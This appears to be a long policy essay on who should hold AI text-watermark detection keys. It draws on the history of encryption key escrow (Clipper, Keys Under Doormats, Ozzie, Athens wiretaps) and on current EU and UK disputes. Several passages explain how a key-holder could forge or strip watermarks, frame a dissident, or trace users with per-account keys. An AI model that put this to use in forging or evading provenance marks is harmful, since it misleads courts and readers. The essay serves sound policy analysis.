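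Someone still has to check what a trusted third party does. In September 2025, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, drew attention to certificates that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare counted twelve, the earliest from February 2024, and said it had no evidence that anyone had abused them (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). It also admitted that its monitoring could not catch certificates issued only for a numerical address, according to ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services*.

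Logging works for certificates because an attacker has to present one to a browser, and the browser can reject any that are missing from the logs. But someone with a stolen detection key can test a dissident's essays on a laptop without producing anything a log could record, and text forged with the key looks the same as text from the provider.

A log could still cover a clearing-house's official acts. It could record a cryptographic commitment to each key on the day it came into use, so that nobody could substitute another key later. It could also record every result, and courts could refuse any result missing from it. If the log identified each tested text by a plain hash, the owner of a leaked memo could hash the memo and discover that someone had submitted it. Adding a random number known only to the submitter to the text before hashing would prevent this.

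### Splitting the key among five bodies

Several organisations could hold a detection key jointly, without any of them having a complete copy. With a method called secret sharing, five organisations can each hold a share of the key so that any three can use it together, but two shares reveal nothing about it. The five might be a university, a press council, a consumer group, an audit firm and a library.

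As an example with small numbers, suppose the key is 6. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, such as 3 and 2, and calculates 6 + 3x + 2x² for x = 1 to 5. The results, 11, 20, 33, 50 and 71, are the five shares. The first three organisations can recover the key as 3 × 11 − 3 × 20 + 33 = 6. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two shares aren't enough, because every possible key has a curve of this kind that passes through both. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that two shares don't make any key more likely than another.

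If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking its share in a year, the chance that three or more leak that year is about 1 in 100,000. Over ten years the chance rises to about 0.75%, because shares leaked in earlier years remain usable. The group should therefore replace the shares periodically, which it can do without changing the key.

Requiring only three of the five organisations to cooperate also protects against lost keys. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an association of cryptographers that needed all three of its trustees to decrypt an election result. One had lost his key, so nobody could recover the result. The association decided to rerun the election and require only two of the three. If five organisations are each unavailable 5% of the time, requiring all five would block 23% of tests, while requiring three would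 block about 0.1%.

These figures assume that the organisations fail independently, but they might all use the same software or be subject to the same government. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) describes a well-established arrangement of this kind for the internet's domain name system. Four times a year, twice at each of two sites, volunteers from several regions help to unlock the equipment that holds the system's master signing key, while others watch a livestream. No one person can unlock all of it. But both sites are in the United States, and the author, one of the volunteers, worries that US government action could keep out volunteers from other countries.

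This kind of ceremony suits rare events, such as opening an escrowed key after a provider goes bankrupt, but it would be far too slow for testing essays. For everyday testing, the organisations would need to compute the result together without assembling the key, since any machine that assembled it could leak it. The VOW system of Luan and colleagues would work well for this because its detector raises numbers to a secret power. Each organisation could raise the number to the power of its own share of the key, and the submitter could combine the three answers. Watermarks based on ordinary hash functions would need much slower methods.

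Splitting the key among several organisations protects only the third party's copy. The provider still needs the key for every token it generates, so if the provider has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the total yearly chance of a leak can't fall below 1%. Three of the organisations could also agree to run secret tests.

### Testing without a key

An auditor could avoid the problem of protecting a key by never having one. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, propose a system called TTP-Detect, in which the auditor compares a suspicious text with fresh samples from the provider's model. It works as follows:

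1. The provider gives the auditor access to its model, with a switch that turns the watermark on or off.
2. The auditor uses 6,000 short prompts to collect marked and unmarked answers, and trains a small model to tell them apart.
3. When a text arrives, the auditor sends its first 50 tokens to the provider's model and requests 16 marked continuations and 16 unmarked ones.
4. The auditor scores how closely the text resembles each group. Three scores use the small model's internal representation of the text, and a fourth uses how predictable another language model finds its words.
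5. A formula combines the four scores, and the auditor compares the total with a threshold set on unmarked text.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two open models and two collections of prompts. The ranges below cover all four combinations.

| Watermark | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 100% | 0–1% |
| Standard green list | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| SynthID-Text | 86–91% | 7–22% |
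| "Unbiased", another non-distortionary scheme | 78–87% | 13–24% |

The method does worst on the non-distortionary watermarks that the large providers prefer, because it looks for differences between marked and unmarked text and those schemes keep the differences small. In the worst SynthID-Text result, the auditor found 87.5% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 21.5% of unmarked ones. At those rates, if 100 of a university's 10,000 essays were marked, only about 4% of the flagged essays would actually be marked. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more marked texts. Each test set also had only 200 pairs of texts, far too few to confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

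Even after attacks such as deleting words, swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing, text with a green-list watermark scored higher than unmarked text about 98% of the time on average. For 300-token texts, the provider took about six seconds to generate the comparison samples, and the auditor's work took less than two seconds.

TTP-Detect needs the provider's cooperation for every test. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could give it samples marked with a different key, so that genuine marked text would no longer resemble them. The auditor could test an old text properly only if the provider kept the old model and its key running. The provider also sees the first 50 tokens of every text tested, which might be enough to identify a leaked memo.

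The switch is also a risk, because anyone who obtains it can use the model without the watermark. A thief who broke into the auditor's systems would find no key but could take the trained detection model. Wang and colleagues found that this detection model can classify texts without any comparison samples, though less accurately for the non-distortionary schemes, so the thief could use it to check whether an edited text still looked marked.

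## What did the disputes over access to encrypted messages establish?

A body that kept copies of the providers' watermark keys would be running an escrow scheme. A government first proposed escrow on a national scale in 1993, for telephone calls. Police, cryptographers and companies have argued ever since about exceptional access, a built-in way for the state to read encrypted data that otherwise only its users could read.

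### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, looks back at how it worked. Every encrypted call began with a copy of that call's own key, locked with another key that the government could obtain. In more detail:

1. The two telephones agreed on a fresh session key for the call.
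2. The calling chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, a secret number fixed at manufacture. It sent the result, with its serial number and a checksum, in a block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
3. Police with a court order recorded the call, opened the field with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number.
4. Two federal agencies each held one share of that chip's unit key. The police obtained both shares and combined them.
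5. With the unit key they recovered the session key, and with the session key they decrypted the call.

Neither agency could open anything by itself, and each court order released the key to only one telephone.

The government classified the chip's cipher, so outsiders could not check the whole design, but Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found a weakness by experimenting with the hardware at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The receiving chip checked the access field only against a short checksum, so a user could find a bogus field that passed and keep the strong encryption without giving the police a way to decrypt the messages.

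The flaw did not let an eavesdropper listen to calls. NIST (1994), the US standards institute and one of the two escrow agencies, answered that the scheme had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. It added that the private sector's use of the chip was voluntary. But that meant a criminal could buy a different telephone. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the programme had collapsed by 1996.

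### The cryptographers' objections

The US government next proposed that private companies should hold the spare keys. Eleven cryptographers and security researchers replied with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), whose objections did not depend on a flaw in any one design. The report started from the agencies' wish for access at short notice, at any hour, without the user's knowledge. A system that provides this must contain a second route to the message that the user cannot see, and somebody has to guard it.

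Whoever guarded the keys could be bribed or could abuse the position. The store of keys would also attract attackers who would not have bothered with a single user. The report also noted that the United States had some 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and that a clerk holding keys would have to decide, quickly and in secret, whether a request from any of them was genuine. A year later, the group wrote in the preface to the 1998 edition that its essential finding remained "substantively unchallenged".

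All eleven came back with four colleagues in 2015, after police chiefs in the United States and Britain had renewed the demand. Their second report, *Keys Under Doormats*, made three further arguments:

- Modern messaging systems use a new key for each session, or even each message, and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access means keeping something that can still open them.
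- Every added feature interacts with others and brings new flaws. Testers would also find it hard to examine this one because the police would use it in secret. Susan Landau, one of the fifteen, has reported that the National Security Agency found security problems in every wiretap-ready telephone switch that manufacturers sent it for testing.
- Whoever held the keys would become a concentrated target. That summer the US government had admitted that intruders had taken the personnel records of millions of federal employees from a single agency.

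The report also discussed which governments would get access. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, must the company give the Chinese police access to their messages? If so, somebody has to decide which countries respect the rule of law enough to qualify. If not, each country may ban the apps that deny its police access.

### The case for access

Supporters of access argue that warrants have never guaranteed that police would find anything, but that no technology before encryption put whole categories of evidence beyond any judge's reach. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home, open a parcel or search a car. On this view, a company that designs a product nobody can open has made a public safety decision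 that belongs to elected governments and independent judges.

Supporters of access have sometimes exaggerated the size of the problem. The FBI said that it could not open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still a lot of investigations.

Cryptographers had also compared access with a perfectly secure system, which nobody has. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, based a 2018 proposal on this point. Each phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key and store the result. Police who had seized the phone and obtained a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key that never left a vault. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently disable it, so the police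 could not alter its contents and the owner would know it had been unlocked.

The proposal answers several of the 1997 objections. The police need the physical device, so they cannot use the method for mass surveillance or in secret, and no government holds a key. On the vault, Ozzie replied that Apple and Google already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, and that anyone who stole one of those could do comparable damage.

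Critics answered that a company uses its signing key occasionally and under the control of a few people, while the vault would handle police requests every day. The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a flaw in the protocol. An attacker could build a fake phone that presented the encrypted passcode from someone else's phone. If the police seized the fake, had the passcode decrypted and typed it in, the fake could send it to the attacker.

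Two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that year that a messaging company could instead silently add the police to a suspect's chat as an extra participant, without changing the encryption or creating a master key. They also argued, according to Martin, that details of any such scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply switch services when that happened. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other signatories objected in 2019 that the app would have to mislead its users about who was in the conversation.

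### Two attempts at common ground

In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. It declined to recommend for or against access and offered eight questions for judging any proposal. The first is whether the proposal would work at the scale, speed and reliability that investigators want. Others concern security, privacy, cost, trade, the law, the reaction of other countries and oversight.

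The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, convened a working group of former intelligence and law enforcement officials, cryptographers and civil liberties lawyers. In its 2019 report, the group rejected as straw men both the position that nobody should look for ways to allow access and the position that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. It saw no workable approach for messages in transit and thought the discussion should concentrate on seized phones, though it did not endorse a design for those either.

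The group did agree on principles for judging access proposals. Specificity requires that the means of opening one phone not work on any other, and that there be no master key that could be used for mass surveillance. Auditability requires that each use be recorded and that the phone's user eventually learn of it. Ozzie's scheme meets the auditability principle better than the specificity principle, because the vault holds a key that works on every phone of a given model.

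### What happened in Athens and in the US carriers

Telephone networks have had built-in access for decades, because many countries require carriers to be able to tap a line when a court orders it. Attackers have exploited this access, as two cases show.

In 2004, intruders installed software in switches belonging to Vodafone Greece. The switches, made by Ericsson, contained functions for lawful wiretaps, but Vodafone had not bought the management program used to order wiretaps and keep a record of them. The intruders' software turned on the wiretap functions directly, hid that it had done so, and copied the calls of more than 100 people, including the prime minister and senior ministers, to prepaid mobile phones.

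The tapping lasted until March 2005. Investigators found it because an update to the rogue software had interfered with text message delivery, and customers complained. Vodafone removed the software at once, which made it much harder to trace whoever was listening. Greek prosecutors later sought the arrest of a man who had worked at the US embassy, but no court has established who was responsible.

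The second case became public in the autumn of 2024, when US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American telecommunications companies. By December the White House had counted nine such companies. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the intruders had taken customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and had copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. CISA then advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind that exceptional access would open.

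The Athens case is the stronger evidence of the two, because the attackers used the wiretap functions themselves to spy on customers. In the American case, investigators have established publicly that the intruders reached law enforcement data, from which a foreign service could have learned which of its agents were under surveillance. They have not established that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems, and call records would have been exposed even without those systems. Lawful wiretaps have also run in many countries for decades with few known abuses of this kind, as supporters of access can fairly point out. But the spying in Athens went undetected for months, until a software error exposed it.

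### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Britain is testing whether a government can stop a company from giving up its own access. By default, Apple keeps the keys to data in iCloud, its online storage service, and can answer a warrant. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most data on the user's devices. In February 2025 the press reported that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain its ability to provide that data. Apple withdrew the setting for new British users. The Record quoted Apple as saying it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would.

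Britain reportedly withdrew that notice, and the Financial Times later reported a second one, believed to apply only to the UK. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the regime, announced in August that Apple had filed a second complaint. The government said throughout that it could neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple one. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the tribunal inferred officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile actors little. The contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

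The EU is negotiating a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Meanwhile, temporary rules that the EU renewed in July let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028. Parliament wants scanning limited to particular suspects and approved by a judge. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported that the Council and the Commission disagree and that governments were discussing how to get round Parliament's negotiators. The next three-way meeting is set for 8 December. By the start of the month, 594 researchers had signed a letter against the scanning,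 partly because false positives would expose innocent people's messages to the authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

The other process is a technology roadmap on encryption, meant to identify lawful ways for police to read encrypted data. Under the terms of reference in the European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption*, any option must leave cybersecurity intact, and the experts must consider attacks by hostile states. The group first met in December 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Access to data for effective law enforcement* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the expected date for results. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quoted a colleague who described the plan as a roadmap for developing "a square that is also round". The lawyers at Inside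 Privacy, in *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*, found no sign that the Commission would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption.

After thirty-three years, governments still want access to encrypted messages, and security researchers have not generally accepted any design for providing it. The lasting objections concern the people and institutions that would hold the keys, and those are the objections to test in the case of watermarks.

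### What each kind of key protects

A watermark detection key differs from an encryption key in that it protects the reliability of claims about where a text came from, not the secrecy of the text, which may be public.

| | Key to encrypted messages | Watermark detection key |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder can do | Read messages that were private | Test a text already in hand, and write text that tests positive |
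| Who has it before any state asks | Only the users, if the service is end-to-end encrypted | The provider, always |
| What a leak damages | The privacy of everyone whose messages the key opens | Confidence in every result that depends on the key |
| Whether a public warning helps | Little, for messages already read | A good deal, because people can stop relying on the results |

A watermark key can produce the mark as well as detect it, so it is more like a key for signing documents than one for reading them. US escrow proposals in the 1990s generally left signature keys out. An investigator may need to read what a suspect wrote but has no legitimate need to sign in the suspect's name, and evidence is less convincing if the police could have produced it themselves.

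*Keys Under Doormats* returned to the problem because encryption had changed. Many systems now use the same key to hide a message and to show that it hasn't been altered, so an agency that obtained the key to read a conversation could also forge messages in it. Designers of encrypted messaging might find a way to avoid this side effect, but with the watermarks now in use, anyone who has the detection key can also forge the watermark.

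### Arguments that carry over

The warning about concentrated targets also applies to watermark keys. End-to-end encryption leaves no central key to steal, so escrow would create a target where none existed. A provider that watermarks text already holds such a key, much as Apple holds the keys to standard iCloud storage. Escrow or a clearing-house would add a second target.

The warning about insiders applies more directly to watermark keys. To abuse Clipper, a corrupt official needed a recording of the call and both shares of the unit key, and each step involved somebody else. An official with a watermark key needs only the text and can test it alone, so Carnegie's principle of auditability is hard to satisfy once a key has left the provider.

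The watermark key also fails the principle of specificity, because one key covers everything the provider's model wrote while the key was in use. A provider could give each customer a separate key and release only the one a court asked about, as with Clipper's telephones, but the watermark would then connect every text to an account.

Deciding which states would qualify for access is harder for watermarks than for encrypted messages. Apple could withdraw a feature in Britain alone, and the second British notice reportedly covered only British users. A provider that uses one key worldwide cannot limit access by country. If it gave the key to the French police, they could detect the watermark in text that the model wrote for someone in Brazil. They could also forge the watermark. Separate keys for each country would limit this, but a text doesn't show which country it came from. The detector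 would have to try every country's keys, and false positives would add up as they do with monthly keys.

### Arguments that lose force

Privacy was at the centre of the encryption dispute, and it matters less here, because a watermark key opens nobody's conversations.

There are two exceptions. If the watermark identifies accounts, someone with the keys and the provider's customer records could trace an anonymous leaflet to the person who had a chatbot write it. And a state that already collects its citizens' messages could test them in bulk to find who uses a foreign AI service. Neither requires breaking encryption, but both would worry the people who objected to Clipper.

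The objection about deleted keys doesn't apply to watermarks either. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that access would force companies to keep keys they could otherwise destroy, but a watermark provider has to keep its old keys anyway, or its detector will no longer recognise older text. Escrow also adds little complexity to the marking software, since it means copying a short number.

The case for police access is also weaker for watermark keys. Police ask for exceptional access to encrypted messages because a warrant served on the company produces nothing they can read. A warrant for a watermark test can succeed because the provider has the key, and the Code of Practice already entitles law enforcement to free tests. An agency that wants its own copy of the key needs some other reason, such as distrust of the provider's answers or a wish to hide what it is testing.

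Watermarks also do badly on the National Academies' first question, whether access would give investigators what they want. The GCHQ officials could argue that criminals would stay with a popular messaging service because their contacts are on it. A propagandist has no similar reason to stay with a watermarked model, and can paraphrase its output or use an open-weight model with no watermark.

### Arguments that grow stronger

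In the encryption dispute, a leak usually harms users of the service, who lose their privacy. A leaked watermark key can harm even people who have never used a chatbot, because a forger can put anyone's name on a text that tests positive for the watermark.

A small amount of forgery can do a lot of damage to the evidence. Take a detector that finds 99.4% of marked texts, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A positive result multiplies the odds that the provider's model wrote the text by about 99,000. Now suppose that the key has leaked and that, among disputed texts the model did not write, one in 1,000 is a forgery. All the forgeries test positive, so the multiplier is

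0.994 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 980.

If one disputed text in 100 is a forgery, the multiplier falls to about 99, little better than the 80 for the university detector, which has a 1% false positive rate. The watermark detector would still pass every laboratory test of its accuracy. A court could not tell which multiplier to use, because nobody would know the true share of forgeries.

The possibility that a detection key has leaked also casts doubt on correct results. Someone who did publish a chatbot's text under their own name can claim that the watermark was forged with a leaked key, and the claim becomes more plausible as more copies of the key exist. A leaked decryption key does not have this effect unless it also allows forgery, because a decrypted message is still evidence of what its author wrote.

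For the same reason, secrecy orders are more dangerous when they cover watermark keys. Apple could not tell its customers about the British notice, but it could withdraw the protection, and people could see that it had. If a government secretly obtained a watermark key, the provider's detector would keep returning the same results, and courts, newspapers and universities would keep relying on them.

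No law required Apple to offer Advanced Data Protection, so it could withdraw the feature instead of weakening it. An AI provider that received a secret demand for its watermark key could not lawfully respond in the same way in the EU, because Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their text. It could contest the order, replace the key and risk a second order, or stop offering the model in the EU.

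## Should governments hold the keys?

Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, police can already send a text to a provider's detector and get an answer for free. A government would want the detection key itself so that it could run tests without the provider's help or knowledge. With the watermarks now in use, the key would also let it forge the watermark. The possible designs for government access differ mainly in when officials could use the key.

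| Design | What the state holds | When it can test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Full deposit | A working copy of every key | At any time, without telling anyone |
| Release by court order | A sealed copy, perhaps split among several bodies | After a judge opens it for a case |
| Deposit on closure | The detector, and in practice the key, once the provider stops its own service | From then on |
| Detector access | No key | Whenever the provider's service answers |

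The Code already provides for deposit on closure and detector access.

### What each design could do

Election interference is the best argument for full deposit. Suppose hundreds of accounts post long, similar stories about a candidate's health three days before a vote. The election agency wants to know that evening whether a chatbot wrote them, and may want to hide the inquiry from the provider, whose owner might support one of the candidates. With its own key, the agency could test every post at once without telling anyone.

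The provider's detector would be about as fast, though, since the Code gives regulators and police unlimited requests. A copy of the key would mainly let them test text in secret. The test would also miss many foreign campaigns, because OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only for users in the EU.

In a fraud case, a watermark mainly helps investigators decide where to send the next warrant. If letters that cheated pensioners out of their savings carry Claude's mark, Anthropic may have records of the account that produced them. A judge can order the provider to test the letters for its mark without releasing the key. If the provider is itself a suspect, whoever holds the sealed copy of the key could run the test instead, or the court could demand a cryptographic proof of the result, like those VOW and PVMark produce. Releasing the key should be a last resort, because investigators could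 use it to test text unrelated to the case and would still know it after the trial.

Deposit on closure has a stronger case, because it preserves evidence that would otherwise disappear. If a provider goes bankrupt in 2030, a court hearing a dispute in 2032 may still need to test a document from 2027. The authorities also could not have forged the watermark in any text that can be dated to before the handover. The remaining problem is the number of copies. Under the Code, the detector goes to the "competent market surveillance authorities", and if every member state took a copy, at least 27 offices would have to guard it. One office could instead run the detector for all of them.

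Public accountability requires only access to a detector, not the keys. An auditor could check for watermarks in reports that a ministry bought from consultants as original work. A regulator could generate text with a provider's product and check that the detector finds the mark. It could also submit texts of known origin alongside suspicious ones to see whether the provider answers honestly, although a provider that lied only about embarrassing texts would pass this test. The AI Act leaves a gap, because its marking duty does not apply to AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes.

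### Framing a dissident

Räz explains that a watermark can identify the source of a text if only the provider knows the key, because nobody else could have produced the pattern except by an unlikely accident. If a state also holds the key, the pattern no longer shows that the text came from the provider.

Suppose a dissident publishes an open letter of 400 tokens. An official with the key to a green-list watermark swaps in about forty green synonyms, enough to make the letter test positive, and the police announce that they found this version on the dissident's laptop. State television reports that a foreign chatbot wrote the letter. Journalists abroad don't trust the police, so they send the text to the provider's detector, and the provider truthfully reports its watermark. Because the journalists trust the provider, they are now more likely to believe the false story.

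The dissident can point to copies of the original that readers saved earlier. But if the police forge a whole new text, such as a private letter, there is no original to compare it with.

A government may not need to forge anything to discredit a dissident who has written a lot. At a 1% false positive rate, testing 300 genuine blog posts has a 95% chance of producing at least one false positive. The government can publish that result and hide the other tests. If it used the provider's detector, the provider might notice the 300 requests. With its own key, the government can run the tests without leaving a record outside its own offices.

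The key would also help a state hide its own use of AI, because officials could remove the watermark from their propaganda with fewer edits and check privately that the text tests negative.

### From detecting to tracing

The watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe only show whether a text came from their models. Researchers have also built marks that identify the user, partly to help catch criminals. Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, argued that stopping some kinds of misuse requires tracing the person responsible. Their method uses each token to encode one part of a hidden message, which can be more than 32 bits long. *DERMARK* (2025) uses more text per bit where the model had less freedom in its wording, and needs 20% fewer tokens per bit than the best earlier method.

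A 32-bit message can distinguish 4.3 billion accounts. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90% accuracy in recovering 32 bits from a 300-token text after paraphrasing. If that figure counts individual bits, as such figures usually do, all 32 would be correct only about 3% of the time. Investigators could instead accept any account whose identifier matches at least 29 of the 32 bits. The right account would then pass about 60% of the time, but if the provider had ten million accounts with random identifiers, about 13 wrong ones would also pass. If investigators checked only fifty suspects, the chance that any innocent one would match is about 1 in 16,000.

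A provider can also trace users with a watermark that carries no message, by giving each account its own key. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested this in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* with nine text watermarks and three image watermarks. They gave each of sixteen simulated users a different key. An observer ran every user's detector on each output and attributed the output to the user with the highest score, if that score passed the threshold. The observer traced at least 96% of outputs to the right user with each of the twelve watermarks.

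Sixteen users is a small number, and the thresholds allowed a 1% false positive rate for each key. At that rate, checking one text against the keys of a million accounts would produce about 10,000 false matches. A rough calculation can show the effect of stricter thresholds, using the earlier example of a watermark that makes 65% of tokens green and keeping the total false positive rate at 1 in 1,000.

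| Accounts to search | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 suspects | 55% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10 million customers | 2% | 36% | over 99% |

A state that already has a list of suspects could often identify the author from one page of watermarked text. Searching all customers requires a longer text, but an anonymous blogger who posts 200 marked tokens at a time will have published enough after five posts, as long as the account's key stays the same.

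Aremu and colleagues answer the objection that the watermark adds no new power because providers already log which account made each request. They argue that the watermark travels with the text instead of staying with the provider as logs do. Anyone with the detector and the list of keys can trace a text they find anywhere, without asking the provider again. An authority that obtains both for one investigation and keeps them can go on tracing the same accounts for as long as their keys stay in use.

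Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key identifies users. OpenAI's assurance, as Rijo reports it, covers only the detector, so the mark could contain identifying information that the detector does not reveal. There is no public evidence that either company uses separate keys for different customers.

If a government ordered a provider to give each user a separate key, outsiders might be able to notice. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier, without access to any keys, on up to 4,000 green-list texts from each of sixteen users with separate keys. It matched 73% of new texts to the right user, compared with 6% for random guessing. When all the users shared one key, accuracy fell to about chance. An auditor could therefore open sixteen accounts, give them the same prompts and see whether a classifier could tell their outputs apart. But Aremu and colleagues expect non-distortionary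 watermarks, the kind that Claude uses, to be harder to distinguish this way, and an audit would also miss a key assigned only to a particular suspect.

The Code offers little protection against watermarks that identify users. It advises signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the optional details they add to metadata, but does not give the same advice for watermarks. Measure 2.3 requires detection results to show any additional information in the watermark. Read literally, that would include an account number, although EU data protection law would restrict who could see it. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on watermarks that carry messages, recommends that providers anonymise or encrypt the messages and that nobody treat a result as the only evidence in a serious case.

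### What limits the police now

The Code requires safeguards for police access but doesn't say what they are. It doesn't require a warrant, limit access to suspected serious crimes, or require anyone to tell the writer about the test. Providers must delete submitted texts, which protects the writer from the provider but also destroys the best record of what the police were testing.

Other laws restrict some police uses of the keys. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive lets police process personal data only when a police task requires it, sets a stricter test for data that reveals political opinions, and requires police to log certain uses of their automated systems. Testing opposition essays in bulk would probably break these rules, but they could be enforced only if someone discovered the testing.

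Aremu and colleagues call for rules on who may authorise repeated tracing, how long authorities may keep the list of keys, and how the people affected can object. A provider could also publish how many tests each country's police request, as many technology companies already do with demands for customer data. But it can count these tests only while the police have to use its detector.

Police outside the EU may face weaker rules. Anthropic includes law enforcement among the groups eligible for its detector. It bases the list on the Code but explicitly limits only the civil society groups to the EU. If police elsewhere get access, European limits on police data won't apply to them.

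### One provider, four governments

One hypothetical case is a provider that has staff and customers in the EU, the United States, China and India and marks all its text with one key. A Chinese provider with European customers comes closer to this than Anthropic or OpenAI, since it would have to mark its text under the AI Act and also answer to the Chinese state. Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit the case because they don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

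Each government has powers it might try to use, although lawmakers did not write them for watermark keys and their reach is uncertain:

- In the EU, market surveillance authorities can request access to a signatory's marking and detection systems.
- In the United States, a court ordered the encrypted email service Lavabit in 2013 to hand over the private keys that protected all its customers' connections, although the investigation concerned one customer. The owner eventually complied and shut the service down.
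- China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. The country's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.
- India's Information Technology Act lets the government order help with decryption, and refusing can mean up to seven years in prison. Rules from 2021 also require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message, which WhatsApp has challenged in court.

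European privacy law might not protect the key. The EU's data protection regulation limits when a foreign court order can force a company to hand over personal data. A list that links keys to accounts is personal data, but a single key shared by all customers probably isn't. The regulation therefore probably gives more protection to the list, which can be used to trace users, than to the shared key, which can be used to forge their texts.

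If the provider gives its key only to the United States, a German court will have reason to doubt a positive result in any case that matters to the US government. India will ask why it should rely on a test that American officials could rig. The provider can also no longer refuse India the key by saying that it shares it with nobody.

If the provider gives the key to all four governments, a positive result is even weaker evidence. Suppose European investigators find the watermark in a disinformation campaign and blame a Chinese company. The company could reply that American or European officials could have forged the mark, and nobody could disprove this from the text alone. There would also be five copies of the key to guard, and each government's copy would attract foreign spies.

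The provider could instead use a different key for each country and give each government only the key for its own country. Officials could then detect or forge only their own country's watermark. But the provider would need to know where its users are, and people can disguise their location. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region".

If each country had its own key, the watermark would also reveal the user's country. If an anonymous article in Danish matches the Indian key, its author was probably using the model in India, where few people write in Danish. The Indian government could learn this without contacting the provider.

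Government-held keys also cause a problem when text crosses a border. If a scammer in Chicago sends a watermarked letter to a victim in Mumbai, the Indian key will not detect the watermark. The Indian police can ask the United States for legal assistance, which often takes months, or demand the American key too. Every government has the same reason to want the others' keys, so they would all tend to end up holding every key. If governments have access to a detector instead, the provider can check the letter against all its keys and give the Indian police only the result.

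### The unexplained seeds

Governments would also have to persuade people that they had handled the keys honestly. The history of the elliptic curves in US cryptographic standards suggests that this can be hard even for an agency that has done nothing wrong.

Elliptic curves are mathematical structures used to encrypt and sign data. In 2000 NIST published a set of them that now secures much of the web. A designer who knew of a secret weakness might choose the numbers that define a curve so that it had that weakness. To make this harder, the designers put a number called a seed through a hash function and used the output to define the curve. This prevented them from choosing the curve directly, but they could still have tried many seeds until they found one that produced a weak curve.

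The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves without explaining where they came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that Solinas tried to reconstruct the seeds to show that they were harmless, but had forgotten the phrase. People also had reason to be suspicious because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

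In October 2026, Anthropic researchers using Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, dates from 16 August 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) rewrote the program and reproduced the seeds. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, which remains unexplained.

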